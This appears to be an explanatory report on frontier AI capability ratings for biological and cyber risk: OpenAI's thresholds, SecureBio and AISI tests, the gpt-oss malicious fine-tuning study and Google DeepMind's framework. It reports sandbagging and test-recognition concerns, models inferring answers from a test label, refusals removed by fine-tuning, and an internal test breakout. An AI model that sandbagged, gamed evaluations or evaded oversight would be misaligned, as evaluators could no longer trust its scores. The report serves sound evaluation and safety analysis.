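| Phage–plasmid evolution | Which mutations will appear next in an evolving system | 12.58 | 9.40 (lower is better) |

These tests can stand in for design because a protein designer has to choose among many possible changes. A protein 400 amino acids long has 7,600 possible single substitutions and almost 29 million possible pairs. Many of these do nothing or break the protein, and laboratories can test only a small share of the possible changes. A model that predicts the results accurately would spare a drug company or an attacker much of the trial and error.

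AAV is a virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics developed the test, in which the model receives 5,000 variants with known results and ranks another 1,100. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means one no better than chance. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288. Astra scored much higher than that, but no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529.

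The other three tests use unpublished laboratory results, so the model can't find the answers online. For SHP2, the score is roughly the share of the variation in the measurements that the model's predictions explain. The coronavirus test uses three bat viruses and 35 versions of the receptor protein they attach to. Its data came from experiments with particles that could not replicate. Astra barely improved on Sol's 0.43 on the coronavirus test, though it did improve on Sol's 0.30 for SHP2.

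The last test follows viruses that infect bacteria, together with small rings of DNA called plasmids, over 30 days. The model sees the mutations so far and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next ones. The score is a negative log-likelihood, which in its usual averaged form is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to a mutation that did appear. If OpenAI uses this form, the gap of 3.18 between Astra and the threshold is large. It means that Astra typically gave the real mutations about 24 times less probability than the threshold requires, since $e^{3.18}$ is about 24.

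Refusals do not explain the low scores. The helpful-only version scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on the coronavirus and evolution tests, but lower on SHP2 (0.35 against 0.40).

### Where the Critical thresholds come from

Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the thresholds are partly guesses. High thresholds are based on real experts' scores, but OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new Critical tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the evolution test. OpenAI says these thresholds are difficult to set and expects to change them.

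A score on a virology test has a clear meaning because virologists can take the test too. But nobody has watched people with different scores on the SHP2 test try to design a pathogen, so there is no observed link between a score of 0.60 and danger. Asking more experts would make their average more stable, but it would not show whether the score is related to danger. OpenAI also introduced the three new tests in the same document as Astra's results, so outsiders could not dispute the thresholds before they knew the scores.

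Still, Astra fell well short on three of the tests, and a modest change to those thresholds would not change the verdict. But Astra was within 0.072 of the AAV threshold, and if the panel had set it at 0.50, both Astra and Sol would have exceeded it.

Two older OpenAI tests also give reason for caution. In one, the model had to identify which of five very similar proteins would bind to a target. The threshold was 30%, and Astra scored 0%, down from 7.6% for Sol. OpenAI did not tell the model that exactly one protein in each set was right, but some interim versions inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true". With that information, picking at random could score about 20%, two-thirds of the threshold.

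The second test asked models to design DNA that binds strongly to the proteins that control genes. Astra beat a free design tool in 11% of cases, far below the threshold of 90%. Another AI model graded the designs, and OpenAI worried that a high score might come from copying that model's mistakes. OpenAI had begun working on replacements for both tests before it started testing Astra, so it did not drop the old tests because of Astra's results.

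OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, makes the 0% look even less informative. The company had laboratories test proteins that its GPT-6 models had designed, and found evidence of binding across five targets. Designing a protein that binds is a different task from picking the best of five near-copies, so both results can be right. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier score that the models were useless at protein binding. The current tests could mislead in the same way, because they measure prediction more directly than design.

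### GPT-6.2 Astra and SecureBio's reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the rating, which was again High for biology and chemistry. He reports that scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose slightly overall on those for the Critical level. He thinks the models probably don't deserve a Critical rating, but he isn't confident. Part of his concern is sandbagging, because GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. The adjustments for refusals would not correct for sandbagging.

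OpenAI also tried some tests that come closer to the parts of the Critical definition that the older tests leave out. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the most relevant one. The firm Sequitur Research asked the model to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms, including designing the experiment, handling samples and recovering from mistakes. Nobody could guide the model once a run had started. The test is directly relevant to whether a model could complete the engineering cycle alone, but OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concern. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility.

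For the ideas stage, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get a helpful-only version of the model to propose new threats. The experts used minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, and concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. This supports the decision not to rate the model Critical, though only two people took part. The Critical threshold also concerns help for experts, who would ask better questions.

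SecureBio has tested a series of OpenAI models before release. In April 2026 it found that GPT-5.5 exceeded all of SecureBio's expert scores on knowledge tests, but the results on longer tasks were less conclusive. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol set new records on most of the knowledge tests. GPT-6 Astra then reached 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio leaves out refused questions (the third method above), so this figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 63.11%.

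SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts the newest model at about 61% on the same test. The model also improved a little on questions about human pathogens, but did worse on molecular biology and on a test of rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio found no distinct jump in capability. A helpful-only version rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, achieving between 78% and 107% of the original performance, depending on the task. That version scored 69.8% on a test of evading DNA-synthesis companies' screening, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

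SecureBio's most useful finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in the screening test when OpenAI's classifiers were switched off. Earlier models had refused every request under the same conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused them all. The model refused every request throughout when the full safeguards were on, so ordinary users would not have got the help. But the finding shows that a layer of protection can disappear between one model and the next without affecting what users see. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after it got access and its final report four days before release.

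### From answers to laboratory work

The High rating rests on the assumption that a model that answers laboratory questions well will also help a novice in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues at the research organisation Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025 and found that models helped novices less than their question scores would suggest.

Researchers recruited 153 undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks needed to build a virus from scratch: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus.

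In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no benefit on its main measure, but could not rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chances. With so few successes, a trial of this size would probably miss a true doubling more than half the time. A fivefold gain, the level that worried Anthropic in its plan-writing trial for Opus 4, looks unlikely for these models in this setting.

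The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among the 128 who stayed for the full study, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of the others. That difference was significant, but it was one of several comparisons, and the people who stayed may have differed from those who left. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points to a positive trend, since the AI group did better on 16 of 17 parts of the work. The same people did all 17 parts, so the results aren't independent. Chance could therefore produce such a lopsided result more easily than it could with independent parts, where it would almost never happen.

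Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for those with only the internet. They also beat the 22.1% average of SecureBio's virologists, though the two groups may not have answered the same questions, and matching virologists on a written test does not mean novices can do a virologist's work.

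*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes the Active Site trial as one of the most rigorous attempts so far to measure this risk empirically. Los Alamos National Laboratory also ran a randomised pilot with OpenAI's o1, but it had only ten participants, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

The trial is not proof of safety, partly because the models it tested are now more than a year old. When Active Site ran it, o3 was already beating most virologists on written questions, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's researchers, so high scores did not guarantee uplift. But today's models are better at long tasks and might help where the earlier ones did not. Students in a study may also be less persistent than someone who wants a weapon, and in 2025 OpenAI's experts were most worried about a resourceful novice who keeps trying.

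Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The participants worked in an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain restricted materials or hide their work. A person could complete all the core tasks and still be far from having a weapon.

The trial tested beginners, so it provides little evidence about experts. If AI mostly speeds up people who can already do the work, the trial would miss the largest effect. OpenAI's advisers expected that pattern. It is a good reason for safeguards that go beyond the High threshold, but not a good reason to claim that a model has crossed that threshold, which is specifically about novices.

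The trial weakens the case that models like those of 2025 had reached High, but supports OpenAI's practice of calling the rating a precaution. The most useful next step would be a larger trial with current models and an easier main task, so that more than nine people succeed. Improved written tests would also help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. Older tests often relied on charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, which may leave out much of the ambiguity of daily laboratory work.

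### Access for vetted biologists

Safeguards that stop novices from getting help with practical virology also block virologists. SecureBio measures both effects with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) sorts the prompts into topics that developers should restrict, topics for verified researchers, and topics that everyone should be able to ask about. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 refused almost all the hazardous prompts but answered only 37% of the harmless or borderline ones. A week later it answered 57% of them, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous prompts. Anthropic had evidently improved its filters with little loss of protection. The change also shows how quickly a description of a model's safeguards at launch can go out of date.

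The middle group of topics is the hardest for a public product to handle, because the right answer depends on who is asking. To address this, OpenAI said when it announced ChatGPT agent in 2025 that it planned to give vetted customers in areas such as biodefence a version that answers dual-use questions in detail but still blocks help with weapons.

OpenAI turned this approach into a product line in 2026. In April, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialised biology model, at first as a research preview. In May, OpenAI extended access to vetted biodefence developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, users had to be qualified scientists, research institutes or government partners working on beneficial uses, and their organisations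 needed strong security and governance.

OpenAI has since widened access to GPT-Rosalind. It opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September and added sponsored access for academic laboratories in October (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations have to apply, and only their approved users can use the model, which can help design and troubleshoot experiments.

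The newest version is GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, covers many of the same tests as Astra's card, including virology troubleshooting and all four predictions for Critical. GPT-Rosalind-6's safeguards include trust-based access and protections in the model and the surrounding system.

Vetting lowers the number of people who could misuse a model, but those who pass are the skilled users whom OpenAI's experts expected to gain most. A dishonest insider or someone using a stolen account could therefore do more with this access than an anonymous novice could with the public product. A developer may also switch off some classifiers for trusted users, which leaves the model's own refusals as one of the few technical barriers. SecureBio found that these refusals had almost disappeared on the screening test in the early version of GPT-6.2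 Astra.

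## gpt-oss: rating a model whose weights anyone can download

OpenAI can limit GPT-Rosalind to vetted organisations because the model runs on computers OpenAI controls. In August 2025 it gave up that control over two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, by publishing their weights under a licence with almost no restrictions. Before the release, it tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger model.

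### What a developer gives up

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on private machines and change it. The developer can't see what people ask the model, close their accounts or screen its answers with a classifier. Nor can the developer take the model back after discovering a dangerous ability. The model may refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, notes that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

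A developer that keeps its model behind an interface can rate it High and still argue that safeguards leave little risk. That argument mostly fails once the weights are public, so the decision to release them depends on the capability rating. The rating also has to cover what a skilled adversary could modify the model to do, which may be well beyond what it can do at release.

Few developers tested the effects of malicious fine-tuning in 2025. Google and Meta had reported how often their open models refused unsafe prompts, but those figures apply only until someone retrains the model. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that Meta and DeepSeek "don't stop to ask in any way visible to us" what malicious fine-tuning might do.

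### Building the worst version

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They acted as this adversary, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, and kept the resulting models private.

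OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. For biology, they then trained it to research questions with a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about protocols with planted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model rated below High, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

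In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the tacit-knowledge test and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. On SecureBio's tests it was about level with o3, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, a skill that some of its training had targeted. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though on most tests another open model came close to the version OpenAI released.

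The cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches, which are not problems specific to hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching open-source code in private, but would probably be noticed trying it on a live network.

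OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area, and the company released gpt-oss.

### How close the biology verdict was

The cybersecurity rating looks sound, but gpt-oss was closer to High in biology than "below High" suggests. According to METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests. A few weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High, although it was only slightly better than its predecessors. OpenAI therefore restricted ChatGPT agent with monitoring and account bans, but let anyone retrain gpt-oss, which was not far behind.

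The case for precaution is stronger for gpt-oss than for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI can't take back weights that people have downloaded, whereas a developer that underrates a closed model can add safeguards later. This weakens one reply OpenAI could make, that it rated ChatGPT agent as it did out of precaution.

The study may also have underestimated what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that an attacker might get more out of the model by training it on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. That filtering had roughly halved several biology datasets during the original training, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

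Wallace and colleagues, however, did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models already were and probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's own tally was eight. METR urgently asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, the only one of the four tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of that test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version.

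METR's review was narrow. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and recommendations counted only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account of the review.

METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for rating a model High in biology and chemistry but would not disclose them. A later decision makes the complaint look better founded. In September 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High although it, like o3, had missed the threshold on ProtocolQA and passed three other tests. The two sets of tests were not identical. Astra passed TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 had scored below the experts. That may explain why OpenAI rated the two models differently, but outsiders cannot confirm it without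 knowing the thresholds.

### Open models in late 2026

The gpt-oss results reflect what open models could do in 2025. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and found a similar gap for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

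Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot. One test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. K3 did much worse at writing exploits for a browser component, where it never achieved full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

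Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found similarly mixed results. K3 was the first open model to solve one of Irregular's long attack scenarios, but it solved none of the open-ended research tasks on real software.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much more capable. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, it matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, which left the gap to the closed frontier about as wide as in July. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that on one of these networks Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. These counts are consistent with comparable performance but are too small to show that Kimi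 is better. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and the model never refused.

By then, the strongest closed models had advanced further. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off. As in AISI's earlier tests, none of these networks had human defenders.

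Much less is known about the gap in biology, and AISI warns against extrapolating from its cyber results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. If the lag in biology is similar, open models passed the level of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High in July 2025, during the first half of 2026. This estimate is inferred from general ability, and a direct test in biology would be much better evidence.

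CAISI did measure refusals, and found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on the refusal test that SecureBio uses, also covers open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Refusal scores for an open model measure only how much help it gives before anyone has tampered with it.

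### What the developers publish

Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber or safeguard benchmarks, according to CAISI, and neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek has a published safety framework. Moonshot has recently done more. When it announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it disclosed that it had removed hacking-related material from training, in what Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls an unusually frank account for a model launch. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

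| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own numbers, its cuts to the model's hacking ability moved it from just above its open rival to just below it. But AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. Both can be right because exploiting single flaws and running a whole attack are different skills, so a developer can meet a standard like Moonshot's on one test and miss it on another.

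The cuts are also small compared with the improvement they were meant to limit. K3.1 Pro still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Because an attacker could try to train the missing skills back in, the 90.5% is a better guide to the worst case than the 81%.

The table also shows how much a released model can improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more computing power used in the last stage of training. The same underlying model therefore went from 33.3% to 90.5%. Few attackers could match Moonshot's resources, but a rival laboratory or a government might. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss assumed a less capable adversary. METR noted that its own review also left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that extensively retrained the model and published the result.

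The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American company Reflection AI published with its first open model in November, covers much more. It has about 40 pages on safety, including biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence and tests by outsiders. For biological weapons, Reflection AI ran a small trial with people, comparing Beam with Kimi K3, and found that neither gave novices material uplift. Like Active Site's trial, it could easily have missed a real effect, but it measures what people can do with the model, which most developers' reports do not.

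### Whether one company's rating still matters

Moonshot's aim, Reflection AI's comparison and OpenAI's rival-release clause all rely on the argument from marginal risk. The argument is partly right for open weights. An attacker who can already download an equally good model gains little from the release of another, while defenders gain a tool they can run privately on their own code.

The marginal-risk comparison fails when developers apply it one release at a time. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the best one already available. Every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, yet after eight releases the chance has more than doubled. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. To measure absolute risk, developers need a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021,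 which OpenAI uses in its biology threshold.

A comparable open model also weakens the case for restricting closed ones. Suppose unrestricted misuse of a new closed model would cause $10 million of expected harm a month, and attackers switch to an open equivalent as soon as one appears. Perfect safeguards would then prevent $80 million of harm if the equivalent took eight months to arrive, and $55 million if it took five and a half. These two delays are the midpoints of AISI's estimates for 2025 and July 2026. The safeguards lose value as the gap narrows, but they still have considerable value, especially if defenders use the time to fix the vulnerabilities the closed model finds.

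That also makes a rating useful as a forecast. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity, in September 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027. The lag could change, but a hospital or water company that waits for an attack by an open model will lose the time the rating gave it to prepare.

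The warning that earlier closed models provide is less useful in biology than in cybersecurity, because vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches. Openly releasing a model that gave novices real help with a dangerous pathogen could do lasting damage even if a similar closed model had existed for six months. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore recommends testing models after adversarial fine-tuning, before release. It also discusses watermarking the weights, which could help trace copies, though further training can weaken or remove the watermark.

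A rating of an open model matters most just before the developer releases the weights, when it can still keep them private. AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. AISI alone published results on K3.1 Pro, the more dangerous model, about a month after people could download it.

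## Gemini: Google DeepMind's critical capability levels and early alerts

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, so that staff can start on safeguards before a model reaches that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and so did the next two flagship models.

Google DeepMind published the first version of its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. It was the third frontier developer to have such a policy, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This section covers version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

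### What the critical levels cover

A critical capability level is the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set each level, Google identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then determines the minimum capabilities a model would need to make one of them possible.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for cyberattacks. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this adds expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the cyber level if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on that scale. Both levels use a world without generative AI as the baseline. The framework also has levels for harmful manipulation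 and for AI that speeds up AI research.

Neither the CBRN level nor the cyber level specifies a number of deaths or dollars, and no test of a model can measure expected harm directly. The CBRN level specifies who gets the help, while the cyber level doesn't specify an attacker. The CBRN level presumably covers more than the novices in OpenAI's definition, since a group with moderate resources could hire someone with training.

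Version 2.0 of the framework, in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more concrete. It set the cyber level at a tenfold or greater cut in the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack. Version 3.0 dropped that figure in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. A tenfold cut is hard to measure, but outsiders could have used numbers to argue about whether a model had reached it.

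Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Of the three misuse areas, only CBRN has one. A model that made moderately damaging cyberattacks much easier would therefore trigger nothing under the framework unless it also came close to the critical level.

| Marker | What it means | What Google does |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked level (CBRN) | Uplift creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | Builds and tests safeguards, and assesses the remaining risk before external release |
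| Alert threshold | The model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment | Works out how close the model is and draws up a response plan |
| Critical level | Uplift adds expected harm on a severe scale | Does everything required at the tracked level and also writes a safety case |

### How an alert threshold works

Google doesn't run its full assessment on every version of a model, so a model could cross a critical level between two assessments. The alert threshold is meant to prevent this. In a simplified case with a single test score, the alert should be at

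$$A = L - g \times m$$

where $L$ is the score at the critical level, $g$ the expected improvement per month and $m$ the number of months between assessments. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 60, models gain 4 points a month and Google assesses them every three months. The alert then belongs at 48. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, it has to drop to 36, or Google has to test more often. The framework provides for both adjustments. In practice, Google can also base an alert on expert assessments and other information.

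An early alert gives a developer time to build classifiers, account checks and security controls, which take months. A developer that starts on them only after a model has become dangerous must either delay the release or go ahead without them. An alert also lets the company act before it has settled whether the model is dangerous.

The "alert reached" label gives little indication of how close a model is to the critical level. In the example above, a model that scores 48 and one that scores 59 would both have reached the alert but not the critical level, although the first has three months of progress left and the second about a week. Google can also move the alert threshold. If staff find that a model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, their response plan may include resetting the alert. This is sensible, because people learn to ignore an alarm that goes off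 too early, but it means that "alert reached" may not refer to the same level of ability in two reports a year apart.

### What Google requires before release

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it accepts the risk through internal governance. Later versions need a new assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk.

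If a model reaches a tracked or critical level for misuse, Google has to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it externally. Google can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models and, following the marginal risk argument, whether rivals already offer the same ability with weaker protection.

For misuse, the deployment requirement applies only to external release, so Google can keep using and developing the model internally. OpenAI's framework is stricter on paper, because a Critical rating halts development. The July 2026 breakout from an internal OpenAI test shows that internal use can also be dangerous. Google covers part of that danger with a separate tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to evade basic oversight and to work out and exploit the details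 of its own situation. When a model reaches that level, Google periodically reviews the risk from misalignment, including from high-risk internal use. A model with strong hacking abilities would not trigger these reviews unless Google also judged it to have reached the stealth and situational awareness level.

Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for protecting the weights at either critical level. This is the second level of a scale by the research organisation RAND, with added measures, such as background checks and a round-the-clock response team, against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google doesn't recommend a higher level for CBRN because it thinks the people who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. For cybersecurity, it says states might well want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but it expects automated defence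 and social adaptation to limit the damage.

The second argument is weaker. Defenders adapt by fixing flaws, but open-source maintainers are far behind on fixes, so a state with a stolen model would have plenty of time to exploit unpatched flaws.

Google can also use weaker security than the recommended level if it judges its protection adequate, for instance because rivals protect similar models no better, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels and the higher security standard, but calls the new governance section "thin" and objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement. The governance section is a single paragraph that refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews without naming a committee or a person who makes the final decision, whereas OpenAI names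 both.

### Gemini 2.5: two alerts in 2025

In its June 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, Google DeepMind disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the critical level. The model had solved six of the 12 hard challenges in a test of key hacking skills. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months. It sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place.

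The second alert was for Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer on difficult problems and explores several ideas in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reported that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach the early alert for uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google responded by introducing safeguards it had planned for the critical level.

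Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Google's Deep Think reached a similar point in biology within about three months. Only Google called its result an alert. The difference in labels partly reflects how each company handles uncertainty, so it does not by itself show that Deep Think was less dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic moved a model up a level when they were unsure whether it had reached that level, while Google has a separate category for a model that is getting close.

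### Gemini 3: the same alert with a higher score

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and covered severe risks in a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). On weapons, the model gave accurate and occasionally actionable information, but its instructions were generally not novel, complete or detailed enough to help the relevant attackers significantly. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level.

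On the cyber evaluations, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had also added 13 harder challenges, and the model completed none of them from start to finish. As before, Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical capability level.

The score nearly doubled, but the label did not change. The first set of challenges is now too easy to measure further progress and the second is still too hard, so a model could improve a lot before either score changed. A score of zero out of 13 on the second set also doesn't rule out some ability, since a model with a one-in-five chance of solving each challenge would fail all 13 about 5% of the time.

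Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in February 2026. According to the card's entry in ConductAtlas, a tracker of companies' policy documents, the model was more capable in cybersecurity than its predecessor and had reached the alert threshold, but not the critical level.

By then, eight months had passed since Google warned that its models might reach the critical level within a few months. Progress on the relevant skills may have been slower than Google expected. The alert may also have been cautious, as alerts should be. Or the new September 2025 definition may have made the level harder to reach. The published ratings fit all three explanations. Under the first two, the warning came early, but under the third, a model could have met the old standard without anyone announcing it.

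### Late and short reports

The early alerts were less useful to outsiders because Google was slow to publish them. In late March 2025, it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, while promoting it as its most capable model. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke commitments Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google's explanation was that the March release was experimental. It published a model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. An AI governance expert told Fortune that the card was "meager" and "worrisome". Fortune also reported a concern about the lack of test results for fine-tuned versions, such as those adapted for cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for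 GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) set out Google's policy of publishing one detailed technical report per model family, once the models were generally available. It also promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". The updated card of 9 May omitted that promise from its introduction.

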